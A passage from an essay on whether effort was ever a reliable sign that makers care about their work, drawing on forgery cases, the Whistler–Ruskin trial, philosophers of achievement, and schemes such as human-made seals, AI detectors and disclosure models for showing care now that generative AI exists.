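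An experiment could test this by randomly assigning beginners to spend six months either drawing or directing an image generator, with the same teacher and the same amount of criticism. Both groups would then choose between finished pictures, explain what was wrong with a flawed one, and direct an AI model they had never used to fix it. If the group that had only directed the generator did as well on all three tasks, illustrators could learn taste without learning to draw.

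## Was effort ever a reliable sign of care?

If AI has spoiled effort as a sign of care, effort must have been a fairly good sign before. A sceptic can reply that it never was, and that AI has only made an old mistake obvious. Such disputes have a long history, and *Is Generative AI in Aesthetics Really New?* (Gal, 2025) compares the present ones with earlier arguments about forgery, mass production and readymades, which are ordinary objects that an artist presents as art. In that history the sceptic can find plenty of makers who worked hard without caring, and others who may have cared a great deal but did little that anyone could see.

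### Hard work for the wrong reasons

Pay is the most common reason people work hard on things they don't care about. An illustrator who draws four hundred bathroom taps for a catalogue may draw each one carefully because the client sends back sloppy work, yet have no interest in taps. Morris's machine-tender was in the same position. Many paid makers do care, but we can't tell which ones from their hours alone.

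Han van Meegeren, whose fake Vermeer sold in 1937, took great trouble over his forgeries. *Artistic Crimes*, by the philosopher Denis Dutton, describes how he used only badger-hair brushes, in case a modern bristle stuck in the paint gave him away. He crushed his own lapis lazuli for pigment, studied seventeenth-century varnish recipes, collected old canvases and perfected a way to produce convincing cracks. At first he planned to let the critics who had ignored his own paintings praise the fake, then humiliate them by confessing. But it made so much money that he kept quiet and painted more. His effort showed how badly he wanted the fakes to pass, but it was no evidence that he cared about the buyers he was cheating.

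### Whistler's two days

The best-known defence of quick work comes from a libel trial. In July 1877 Ruskin, by then England's leading art critic, attacked the painter James McNeill Whistler over *Nocturne in Black and Gold*, a picture of fireworks priced at 200 guineas. Ruskin wrote that he had never expected to hear a coxcomb (a conceited fool) ask so much for "flinging a pot of paint in the public's face". Whistler sued him for £1,000, and the case opened on 25 November 1878, according to COVE's *Whistler-Ruskin trial opens*.

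Whistler printed his own version of the cross-examination in *The Gentle Art of Making Enemies*. Ruskin's barrister asked how long he had taken to "knock off" the picture. Whistler said about a day, or two if he had added a few touches the next morning. The barrister asked whether the 200 guineas was for two days' labour, and Whistler replied, "No;—I ask it for the knowledge of a lifetime." *Whistler's lawsuit* (2004) words the reply slightly differently, with the knowledge gained "in the work of a lifetime".

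The painter Edward Burne-Jones, who gave evidence for Ruskin, did judge by labour. He admitted that one of the nocturnes had fine colour and atmosphere but thought 200 guineas a large price considering "the amount of earnest work done for a smaller sum". Frankel, in *On the Whistler-Ruskin Trial, 1878*, explains that Whistler had trained himself to paint fast, with thinned oils on a canvas he had stained beforehand, and that others besides Ruskin mistook this speed for a lack of finish. The jury found for Whistler, though Frankel points out that the verdict didn't vindicate the paintings. The jury awarded him one farthing, the smallest coin there was, and no costs, and the case bankrupted him.

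Ruskin had praised the rough goblins on old cathedrals, but he saw only conceit in Whistler's loose brushwork. These opposite judgments of roughness are awkward for anyone who trusts such signs of care.

Whistler's answer helps the sceptic less than it first seems to. He still defended the price by pointing to effort, though it was past effort that nobody in court could see. A lifetime of practice is also evidence of skill, and a skilled painter may be indifferent to a particular picture. Whistler told the court that he had painted this one conscientiously, but the number of days he spent on it couldn't confirm or refute that.

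### Effort that makers hide

Some makers have hidden their effort on purpose. In *The Book of the Courtier*, a 1528 guide to behaviour at court, Castiglione recommended what he called *sprezzatura*, a studied carelessness that makes difficult things look as though they took no effort and hardly any thought. Cambridge University Library's *A Studied Carelessness* explains that this ease was an illusion, which would have taken a courtier considerable time and effort to perfect. Castiglione also repeats a story that the Greek painter Apelles criticised another painter, Protogenes, for not knowing when to take his hand off the picture, which suggests that caring about a work can mean stopping.

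People who shared this ideal would have seen visible strain as a sign of clumsiness. Arielli (2024), in *Effort in Aesthetic Appreciation*, describes how Romantic writers later played down careful attention to form but greatly admired inner struggle. So audiences have disagreed about what kind of effort to look for, and about whether seeing it should raise their opinion of the maker.

But Castiglione's ideal depends on effort. He thought ease wins admiration because everyone knows how difficult the thing is. If anybody could improvise a sonnet, doing it casually would impress no one. AI therefore weakens this sign too, since an elegant page that looks effortless may really have taken no effort. The courtier also isn't a very good example of care, because Castiglione advised him to display his skills in front of other people, preferably his prince.

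### Choosing and delegating

Some artworks don't depend on being made by hand. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a factory-made urinal to an exhibition under the title *Fountain*. According to Schirn's *Alfred Stieglitz, Photograph of Marcel Duchamps «Fountain», 1917*, the artist's whole contribution to a readymade like this is to select an object and give it a new context, sometimes with a small change such as a signature. An unsigned editorial at the time defended *Fountain*, arguing that it didn't matter whether the artist had made it with his own hands, because he had chosen it.

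The labour in Duchamp's *Fountain* was the factory's, so it can't be used to judge Duchamp. *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art* (Irvin, 2005) suggests that artists count as authors of what they borrow because they bear ultimate responsibility for what they are trying to do with it, whereas the nature of forgery largely decides a forger's aims. This helps explain how artists can be authors of work they didn't make by hand. But authorship in this sense is little evidence of care, because Duchamp may have been keener to provoke his audience than to serve it.

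Workshops had separated an artist's labour from the artist's name long before AI. Büttner's *The Hands of Rubens* discusses an old treatise on how Peter Paul Rubens ran his Antwerp studio in the seventeenth century. According to the treatise, Rubens supplied quick, loose compositions, did little more than the final retouching, and painted only about two hundred smaller pictures entirely by himself. Scholars have trouble checking this because they know little about how his assistants painted. They can't identify a single painting by Willem Panneels, who managed the workshop while Rubens was in England.

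Rubens's letters suggest that his clients cared whether he had painted a picture himself. Artdaily's *The Museo Nacional del Prado installs "Rubens's workshop"* quotes one from 1618, in which he assured a client that certain pictures were not mere copies, because he had retouched them so well that they were "hardly to be distinguished from originals". In 1621 he wrote that a client had never made it clear whether he wanted "a true and entire original" or a picture that Rubens had only retouched. If the two looked so alike, buyers had to take Rubens's word for who had painted what. An assistant who disliked the subject might have done the weeks of work that a buyer admired in a large canvas, while the person who cared how it turned out spent only an afternoon on it.

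### Cameras and ready-made trees

Earlier tools had also cut the labour of making things. Photography removed most of the work of producing a likeness, and in 1859 the French poet Charles Baudelaire complained that it had become a refuge for failed painters who lacked talent or were too lazy to finish their studies. Game developers have long been able to buy ready-made trees, characters and sounds. Players call a game thrown together from such parts an "asset flip".

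Neither tool ended careful work. *Made by and for humans?*, a book chapter on AI and aesthetics, points out that painting stayed relevant after photography by moving beyond realistic depiction. Similarly, handmade furniture and clothing survived the factory as a niche for people who value human effort or enjoy making things. A developer who buys her trees can use the month she saves to work on how it feels to climb them. The sceptic can conclude that people who lose one sign of effort learn to look for another.

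Audiences adjusted to cameras partly because they usually knew when they were looking at a photograph, so they could still assume that a person had painted an oil portrait. Similarly, players who notice the same tree in three games can work out that the developers bought it. An image generator, however, can imitate oil paint and produce a new tree every time, and people in Horton's pilot couldn't tell AI pictures from human ones.

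### A bad sign can still be worth having

These cases prove that effort can mislead, but they don't show how often it did. By Bayes' rule, effort is evidence of care as long as it is more common among makers who care than among those who don't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of every 1,000 makers care about their work, and that half of them work long hours, compared with a fifth of the other 800. Then 100 of the makers who work long hours care and 160 don't. A sceptic could point to those 160, and to the 100 makers who care but work short hours. Even so, learning that a maker worked long hours should raise the estimated chance that they care from 20% to 38%, and learning that the hours were short should lower it to about 14%. That difference is large enough to help a reader choose among a thousand essays.

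The sceptic's examples also suggest that effort is most likely to mislead when the maker is working for a reward. Van Meegeren had buyers, the courtier had a prince to please, and the catalogue illustrator had a client. Effort is weaker evidence of care when a reward like these could explain it. No comparable reward explains why Royalty made Flappy Bird out of file names. Effort was probably always a better sign of care in hobbies, presents and unpaid software than in galleries and shops.

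Few studies seem to have directly measured whether real makers resembled the invented ones. For a broad sample of works from before generative AI, researchers would need to know how long each maker worked, how much effort an audience saw in the result, and how much the maker cared. Care is the hardest to measure, because makers who want praise will say that they cared. What makers do when they gain nothing by it would be better evidence.

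Small games would be a good place to test this. Researchers could take several hundred released before 2022, estimate the hours spent on each from saved versions of the project files, and ask players to guess the effort without telling them how the developers worked. They could then check which developers kept fixing faults after sales had stopped and few people still played. If those developers had worked longer than others with similar skill, income and hopes of sales, effort was a sign of care. If players also guessed that more effort had gone into those developers' games, audiences could have used effort to judge who cared.

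Existing studies cover only parts of this question. The experiments on the effort heuristic, which have had mixed replications, dealt only with perceived effort. Galdin and Silbert recorded the time freelancers actually spent, but they were studying ability rather than care. Carson's participants rated both love and effort, but only from memory. The advertising slogans suggest that real effort may not show in the result. If it doesn't, an audience can't use it to judge care, even if makers who care more do put in more effort.

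### Art as something a person did

People might have good reason to value effort even if it had never been a sign of care. Some philosophers hold that what the maker did is part of what we appreciate in a work.

Dutton imagines a man called Smith who is enthralled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*. His friend Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers then sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the sound is the same.

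Dutton thinks there is something legitimate in Smith's reaction. He argues that every work of art, including a painting or a novel, results from a performance in which someone solved problems and overcame obstacles with the materials available. To judge a performance, people have to know what counts as success in that kind of work, and in piano playing that includes producing the music with ten fingers. He also gives an example from fifteenth-century Italy, where convention required painters to give the Madonna a red robe and a blue cloak, a warm colour beside a cool one. Ghirlandaio shrank the cloak and toned it down with grey, while Filippino Lippi covered the robe completely. Viewers can enjoy the colours without knowing the convention, but they need to know it to see how each painter worked around it.

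Dutton thinks forgery is wrong because it misrepresents what somebody achieved. A false signature does this, but so does a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a prepared piece, even if every note is his own. Dutton doesn't object to new tools. If speeding up recordings became normal, listeners could learn to admire the engineering, as long as they knew about it. By the same reasoning, a picture made with AI can be a real achievement, but a different one from a picture painted by hand, and viewers need to know which they are looking at.

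Dutton is answering Arthur Koestler and Alfred Lessing, who argued that if nobody can tell a forgery from an original by looking, the difference can't affect aesthetic merit. Koestler thought that people who insist on the original are confused or snobbish. This objection has some force, because someone can love a tune without knowing who wrote it or how long it took. Dutton argues that achievement is part of the concept of art, but that doesn't settle how much achievement should matter compared with the pleasure of listening. Still, when Smith praised the pianist's dazzling speed, he was wrong to credit the pianist with something the pianist hadn't done, however good the recording sounded.

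Achievement isn't the same as care, though. In 2014 the American television programme *60 Minutes* profiled Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger whose fakes had hung in the Metropolitan Museum. Taylor (2021) reports in *Art Forgers and the Deconstruction of Genius* that viewers overwhelmingly admired him, and that one loved that he had fooled the experts. Dutton could accept their admiration, because they knew what Beltracchi had done, but they were admiring the skill and nerve of a man who had deceived his buyers.

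### Why difficulty might be good in itself

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives a more direct reason to value effort. She defines an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in some product, even a worthless one. Simply being on top of Everest has no value, but climbing it is an achievement, while going up by helicopter hardly is. Difficulty also depends on the person, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a man with one arm.

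Bradford's explanation draws on perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Reason is the usual example. Bradford adds the will, which people exercise extensively whenever they do something difficult, so difficult work is good partly for its own sake. She accepts that doing laundry with a washboard would then count as an achievement, but she thinks people shouldn't take it up, partly because they have more valuable achievements to pursue. She also notes that many people bake bread and brew beer at home even though they could easily get better bread and beer elsewhere.

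AI often removes the difficulty that Bradford thinks an achievement requires, so on her view someone who struggles for three years to write a novel has achieved something that someone who prompts for an equally good one has not, even if neither thinks about readers. But directing AI can be difficult too. If Jason Allen's long series of prompts took real effort and he knew what he was doing, his prize-winning picture was an achievement of its own kind.

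Bradford's theory has trouble with people who are very good at what they do. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, considers a virtuoso who plays a Paganini caprice without effort. Bradford replies that the piece is difficult for violinists in general, but playing it is no achievement for him. She could add that his years of training were an achievement. Hirji then supposes that the virtuoso injures his wrist just before the concert. He has trained exactly as much but seems to have achieved less, so the effortless performance must count for something too. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, also denies that difficulty is only a matter of effort. As Hirji explains von Kriegstein's view, an activity can be difficult because an average adult would probably fail at it. By that standard, what the virtuoso and Whistler did would be difficult.

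Hirji adapts another case from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and the time to write masterpieces, while Judith faces housework, a forced marriage and ridicule, and manages only a few middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If the value of an achievement rises with its difficulty, Judith's sonnets are a greater achievement than William's masterpieces, and greater than the better poems she could have written if she had been free. Hirji finds this hard to accept, because Judith's misfortune was that she never got to use her talent. Much of her struggle was against obstacles to writing at all, rather than with the poems themselves.

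Hirji therefore proposes that people achieve something when they fully exercise any of a range of capacities, including the will and musical and creative capacities. On this view, it matters which difficulties AI removes. AI may have removed a struggle like Judith's for the game developer who wanted to concentrate on design, but that same struggle was the work itself for a developer whose craft is programming.

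If Dutton or Bradford is even partly right, showing that effort is a poor clue to care doesn't show that effort is unimportant, because better evidence of care couldn't replace an achievement. Suppose Smith learned for certain that the engineer who sped up the recording adored Liszt and worried about every listener. He would have proof that the engineer cared, but he still wouldn't have heard anyone play the *Études* at that speed.

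### Whose effort is in an AI picture?

Arielli defends AI-made work by arguing that it contains more effort than people think. He begins with a fan who sent the songwriter Nick Cave a song that ChatGPT had written in Cave's style. Cave hated it, and replied that songs arise out of suffering and that "data doesn't suffer". Arielli answers that serious artists who use AI often work hard to get what they want, and he proposes two other kinds of effort that audiences might learn to appreciate.

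Distributed effort is the work of everyone who contributed indirectly to the result, including the artists whose pictures are in the training data and the engineers who built the system. Artificial effort is the machine's work, such as the computation and energy it uses. Arielli suggests that the apparent ease of AI could be a kind of artificial *sprezzatura*, which hides this labour as a courtier hid his practice.

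He also suggests an experiment in which people see AI-made pictures or texts and are told that the machine spent more or less time or computation on them. Buell and Norton's travel website study gives some reason to expect an effect. But people there responded to the display of work rather than its amount, and they might treat computation the same way.

Arielli himself raises a problem with distributed effort. People don't normally credit a painting with the labour of all the earlier painters who influenced it, because those painters weren't working together on it. He also describes an experiment by Smith and Newman in which readers rated poems lower when told that three people had written them instead of one. Readers who knew nothing about the authors rated the two kinds of poem about the same. Sharing the work among millions of people is therefore unlikely to raise a poem's standing.

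It is even harder to see how such effort could express care for a particular work. An illustrator who drew foxes for a children's book in 2009 may have cared deeply about that book and its young readers. If an AI trained on her drawings later generated a fox for a birthday card, she would not know about the card, and she may be angry that her drawings helped to make it. Members of a film crew, by contrast, know which film they are making and can all want it to be good.

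The engineers have a better claim. They may sincerely want their system to make good pictures for everyone who uses it, and their care contributes to the card much as a piano maker's care contributes to a concert. But the same care contributes to a picture of a fox that a swindler generates for a fake charity appeal, so it can't help anyone tell the loving card from the fake appeal.

Artificial effort is no better as a sign of care. Arielli cites the philosopher Olivier Massin, who defines effort as a force that someone intentionally exerts against resistance. A longer computation meets that definition only if the machine intends something. The effort would express care for the card only if the machine also wanted the card to please the person who opens it.

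If anyone cared about this card, it was the person who asked for the picture. Irvin's test supports this, since that person had to decide what the card was for and answer for the result. Perhaps they remembered that their friend loves foxes, rejected eleven foxes that looked sly and kept the twelfth. The labour in the training data doesn't show whether they cared, because it would have been there even if they had sent the first fox they got.

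## How can makers show care now?

Someone who rejected eleven AI-made foxes before choosing one for a friend's birthday card can't easily prove it, because someone who used the first fox could claim the same. Makers, writers' groups and certification companies have proposed other ways to show care or human work. To judge each sign, it helps to ask whether it is easier to produce for a maker who cares than for one who doesn't, whether an indifferent maker can fake it, and whether the audience can check it.

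### Records of the process

A maker can publish her drafts, a document's version history or a film of herself at work. This takes little extra effort if she did the work, since the drafts already exist and a camera can run while she draws, but a maker who skipped the work has to fake the record.

Audiences say they want to see evidence of effort. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 people, described in the paper as university students, although only 50 gave "student" as their occupation. When asked what makes effort most visible, participants chose process videos most often (23.1% of answers), followed by time spent (15.6%) and written explanations (15.0%). Mistakes and imperfections ranked lower. Most participants (72.9%) also said they would pay more for human-made work, and the paper calls this extra value the struggle premium.

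We can't tell from the survey what people would be paying for. Participants were asked to choose between a human work with visible effort and an AI work with no process, so they may have wanted the person, the effort or both. They didn't have to spend any money, and they had just looked at artworks accompanied by signs of effort, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers report that such signs improved opinions of AI work too, but they give no figure, and their questionnaire has no question comparing AI work with and without them.

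Process records can also be faked. The developer of WritersLogic, a tool for proving authorship, says that every writer they spoke to planned to rely on drafts as proof, but that revisions are just as easy to fake. The developer, who has a product to sell, wrote this in a reader comment on Jane Friedman's *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification and Their Comprehensive Response*. WritersLogic records the pattern of a person's writing as it happens, but a writer could type out an AI-written story by hand, as some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did with code.

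At 50 words a minute, retyping a 90,000-word novel would take 30 hours, which would put off the indifferent maker in the earlier example, who gives up after about 17 hours. Retyping a 500-word essay would take ten minutes. A typing record is therefore better evidence for a novel than for an essay, unless the faker has software that imitates typing.

A group that includes Adobe, Google and the BBC has developed Content Credentials for pictures and video. These are signed data attached to a file that can show who made it, what device they used and how it was edited. Some phones and cameras attach the data automatically. The Reuters Institute points out that someone can photograph an AI-made picture with such a device and get a genuine credential that identifies it as a camera photo. The data can also disappear when people upload or screenshot the file.

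Records of how a work was made can also be hard to check. Someone too busy to read an essay carefully is unlikely to read six drafts of it, though a one-minute film of a drawing taking shape is easy to watch. Even a complete and honest record mostly shows effort, and van Meegeren put plenty of effort into his forgeries.

### Human-made seals

A seal is a provenance label that shows whether a person or AI made the work. Audiences can rely on it instead of checking for themselves, but only if someone else has checked. PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026) reports that BBC News found at least eight schemes offering such labels. A consumer expert told the BBC that the schemes' competing definitions of "human-made" were confusing people.

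The "No Gen AI" seal for games relies entirely on the developer's word. The independent studio Polygon Treehouse and other developers launched it in February 2025. GamingOnLinux (2025) welcomed it partly because Steam's AI notices are easy to miss at the bottom of a store page. Polygon Treehouse's *The No Gen AI Seal* invites developers to save the image for free and display it wherever they like. They don't have to apply to anyone, and Wen reports that the studio hasn't tracked how many developers use it.

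Makers can apply for a certificate from ProudlyHuman, a company that Australia's former Chief Scientist Alan Finkel founded with Trevor Woods. According to the Reuters Institute, applicants verify an email address and phone number, pay a fee and declare that they used no more than a minimal amount of generative AI. For text, the company combines the results of several AI detectors into a percentage. It refuses the certificate if the percentage is above a certain threshold and sends unclear cases to a human reviewer. Applicants can appeal. The company later checks that the published version matches the one it approved.

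The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has a scheme that falls between the two. Its *Human Authored FAQ* explains that authors certify their own books but have to prove their identity and sign a contract for each title. Each book gets a number in a public register.

| | No Gen AI | Human Authored | ProudlyHuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the claim | Nobody | Nobody reads the book, but the Guild confirms the author's identity | The company, with detectors and sometimes a reviewer |
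| What counts as AI use | Generated pictures, film, audio or writing | More than a trifling amount of AI text | More than a minimal amount of generative AI |
| Price of an honest claim | Free | Free for members, $10 a title for others | A fee |
| Cost of a false claim | No stated penalty | Liability for breach of contract, trademark infringement and possibly fraud | Loss of the fee and no certificate, if the checks catch it |

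The definitions leave difficult cases. Polygon Treehouse says the seal means a developer used no generative AI, but its description of the technology doesn't mention code, so it's unclear whether the ten lines of code in *Big Walk* would count. A rival scheme, *The official label for games without generative AI*, explicitly covers code, marketing and translation. The Authors Guild originally allowed authors to use AI for brainstorming and outlining. Writers objected that a detailed AI outline could replace much of the creative work, and the Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* announced that it had dropped both words from the definition. The Guild's FAQ still permits both uses if no AI-written text ends up in the book.

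Checking for AI text helps most against careless cheats. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-founded a publication about digital deception, tested Pangram, one of the best-rated detectors, on 588 AI-written texts designed to exploit its weaknesses, such as rhyme and archaic language. Pangram classified 86% of them as human. Suppose 1,000 writers apply for a seal certifying that their work is human-written, and 100 of them used AI. The check wrongly refuses 1% of the honest writers. If it catches 95 of the 100 cheats, fewer than 1% of the seals it grants will be false. If 86 cheats pass by disguising their text, almost 9% will be false, compared with 10% without any check.

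Books By People, a British scheme for publishers, reviews a book's manuscript history and accounts of how it was written instead of relying on AI detectors. One of its founders told Publishers Weekly (2025) that detectors are too easy to fool and make too many mistakes. The scheme's seal is only as reliable as the records it reviews.

The Guild relies on the threat of a lawsuit to deter false certification. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Friedman that few authors would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a false certificate. If a false seal brought an author $500 in extra sales and getting caught cost $100,000, she would lose money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeded 0.5%. An honest author pays at most $10 and has little to fear, so the seal can be a good signal without being expensive for her. But the Guild says it knows of no reliable test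 for AI text, so even a 0.5% chance of catching a false claim may be hard to achieve.

Friedman worries less about scammers than about ordinary authors who aren't honest about their AI use, or who think their own use is acceptable. She says no study shows that a human-authorship seal makes a book more valuable in the market, which fits Lim's finding that a human-made label added no clear credit to a video. Even so, demand for such seals may be growing, since the Writers' Union of Canada launched its own scheme in late November (Degen, 2026, *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*).

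Even a perfectly reliable seal would be little evidence of care. A novelist who writes a thriller in nine days without AI and doesn't care whether anyone enjoys it can use the Guild's mark, but an author who spends five years on a memoir and has AI draft one chapter can't.

### When it pays to admit using AI

Makers who do use AI have to decide whether to say so. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model this decision on a platform, such as YouTube, that requires disclosure but can't always detect a false claim. Each maker can work by hand, use AI and hide it, or use AI and admit it. Leaving out the platform's commission, the last two choices bring the maker:

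Hiding: b × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − b) × v − a

Admitting: f × v − a

Here v is what the AI-made work would earn if people thought a person had made it, and a is the cost of making it with AI. If the audience knows about the AI, the work earns a fraction f of v. The platform catches hidden AI use with probability b. A maker who is caught pays a penalty p and keeps only a fraction k of fv, because people trust her less.

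For example, suppose any work that seems human-made earns 100 and costs 60 to make by hand or 20 with AI. The platform detects 60% of hidden AI use, exposure removes a further fifth of the earnings, and there is no penalty.

| Share of value left once people know about the AI | By hand | Hiding AI | Admitting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 34 | 10 |
| 50% | 40 | 44 | 30 |
| 90% | 40 | 63 | 70 |

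Makers work by hand when their audiences strongly dislike AI, and they admit using it when their audiences hardly mind. They gain by hiding AI use when admitting it would leave them with between about 42% and 77% of the value, because that loss is too large to accept but too small to make handwork worthwhile. If the platform charged a penalty of 20 to everyone it caught, hiding would never be the best choice. Makers would switch to handwork if admitting AI use would leave them with less than 60% of the value, and to admitting it if they would keep more.

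A platform may not want to charge that penalty, because it takes a share of whatever people watch. Wu and colleagues find that once AI work is good enough, the platform earns the most by charging no penalty. At that stage nobody works by hand, and makers either hide their AI use or admit it. They also find that a disclosure rule lowers makers' total profit compared with leaving the labelling to the platform's detector. The model assumes that if the detector flags handmade work by mistake, an appeal always succeeds and costs nothing. The experience of Abandoned Sheep, a studio that players twice accused of using AI for hand-drawn pictures, casts doubt on that assumption.

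All the makers in the model want only profit, so the results also suggest when admitting to AI use is evidence of care. A maker whose audience doesn't mind AI gains by admitting it, whether or not she cares about that audience. But in the middle row of the table, a maker who admits it earns 14 less than if she hid it. House House made a similar choice when it told the festival about its chatbots. Honesty about tools is only a small part of care, but it shows some concern for the people who receive the work.

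### Past work

A maker's earlier work is also evidence of care. Employers similarly turned to work histories when AI made application letters less useful. An indifferent newcomer can't produce fifteen years of odd websites in a weekend. Work from before about 2022 is especially persuasive because the maker couldn't have generated it with today's tools. Audiences can check it if other people saved it or wrote about it at the time. Morry Kolman's selfie project provides this kind of evidence for GardenCam.

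Relying on a maker's track record leaves out beginners who care about their work, as on Freelancer.com. AI also makes newer records, such as GitHub profiles, easier to inflate. But a good reputation gives a maker something to lose if she lies about how she works.

An artist's past work may still earn them credit when AI makes the new picture. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) reports two studies with 774 people in Britain. Participants judged identical paintings that the researchers described as handmade, made by a standard image generator, or made by an AI system personalised to the artist. People gave the artist more credit, and saw them more as the author, when the AI was personalised than when it was standard. Personalisation didn't make the picture seem more beautiful or make people more willing to call it "true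 art".

The extra credit fits Whistler's defence of his price and Dutton's distinction between an achievement and its appearance. But participants only read that the AI was personalised. A buyer couldn't tell this from the picture, and any seller could claim it. An artist may also train a model on her best paintings so that she can fill commissions without thinking about them.

### Live and physical making

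Some activities are still hard. Royalty has been drawn to weightlifting and the piano, which are as difficult as they were five years ago. His friend Brian Moore thinks AI has made software too easy but has left hardware "hard enough to be worth the challenge". A hand-built object can still take the 17 to 50 hours that, in the earlier example, only the caring maker will put in.

Live performance is also easy to check, because the audience is there while it happens, and someone who can't play the piano can't fake a recital. But the audience mostly sees skill, which doesn't prove care, since a bored professional may play better than a devoted amateur. Physical objects lose much of their advantage online, where buyers see only photographs that AI could have made. Neither option helps novelists much, because readers won't watch them write.

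### Care in the work itself

Audiences can also look for care in details that fit the people a work is for. AI can now tailor a freelancer's proposal to a job post, so a detail is better evidence of care when the maker had to learn something that wasn't in the post.

If the volunteer with the bus timetables adds that the number 14 skips the hospital on market days, passengers have reason to think she looked into it. She had to ask a driver or go and watch, and that effort is more worthwhile for someone who wants people to reach the hospital than for someone who doesn't care. An indifferent maker could invent a similar note, but the first passenger to rely on it would find out. If he checked the facts just to look caring, passengers would still have the information they needed. However, only people who know the town or use the buses will notice this sign of care.

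Continued maintenance can also show care, but it takes longer. Half an hour of fixes every month for five years adds up to 30 hours. With the earlier figures, that is a burden of 6 for the caring maker and 18 for the indifferent one, so a reward of 10 makes it worthwhile only for the caring maker. Anyone can check the dates of the updates, and a maker can't produce five years of them overnight. But AI could cut the half hour to a few minutes, and a developer with paying subscribers has reason to keep fixing a program without caring about it. Maintenance is most convincing after the money and attention have gone, so it does little to help someone who is about to publish her first game.

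Looking after a program also means understanding it. *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, posted on the developer forum of the 3D graphics program Blender, objects to contributors submitting AI-generated code they may not fully understand. It says teaching newcomers is worthwhile even when a reviewer could make the change faster alone, but that reviewers should know whether there is a person to teach. A contributor who can answer questions about a change, and comes back when it breaks, gives reviewers better evidence of that than a polished first version does.

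### Typos and rough drawings

The easiest proposal to follow is to leave the work imperfect. Royalty observes that crude, Microsoft Paint-style pictures now seem more human than detailed, funny ones. The Reuters Institute reports that some writers put typos or mannerisms into articles, emails and cover letters so that people won't suspect them of using AI.

*The Messiness Premium*, an essay by a professional video maker, describes a team that polished a video and got the comment, "It feels kind of AI?" A thirty-second outtake that a colleague had shot on a phone, with a stumble left in and a window glaring behind the speaker, got a much bigger response. One comparison doesn't prove that roughness was the reason, and imperfections did poorly in Sultana's survey. The essay's more useful point is that roughness is believable only while people who want to look good avoid it, and brands have already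 begun to manufacture shaky footage and bloopers.

Typos can quickly lose their value as a sign that a person wrote something. Suppose that 30% of the emails people write themselves contain a typo, compared with 2% of those AI writes for them. If the two kinds are equally common, an email with a typo has a 94% chance of being human-written. Once AI users start asking for typos and 30% of their emails contain one, the chance falls to 50%, the same as for an email picked at random. Writers who want to seem human then need a different kind of mistake, which AI users can copy as soon as they hear about it.

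A typo in an email is at best evidence that a person typed it. Careful writers usually remove typos because they distract the reader, so a writer who adds one to look human makes the email slightly worse for the recipient.
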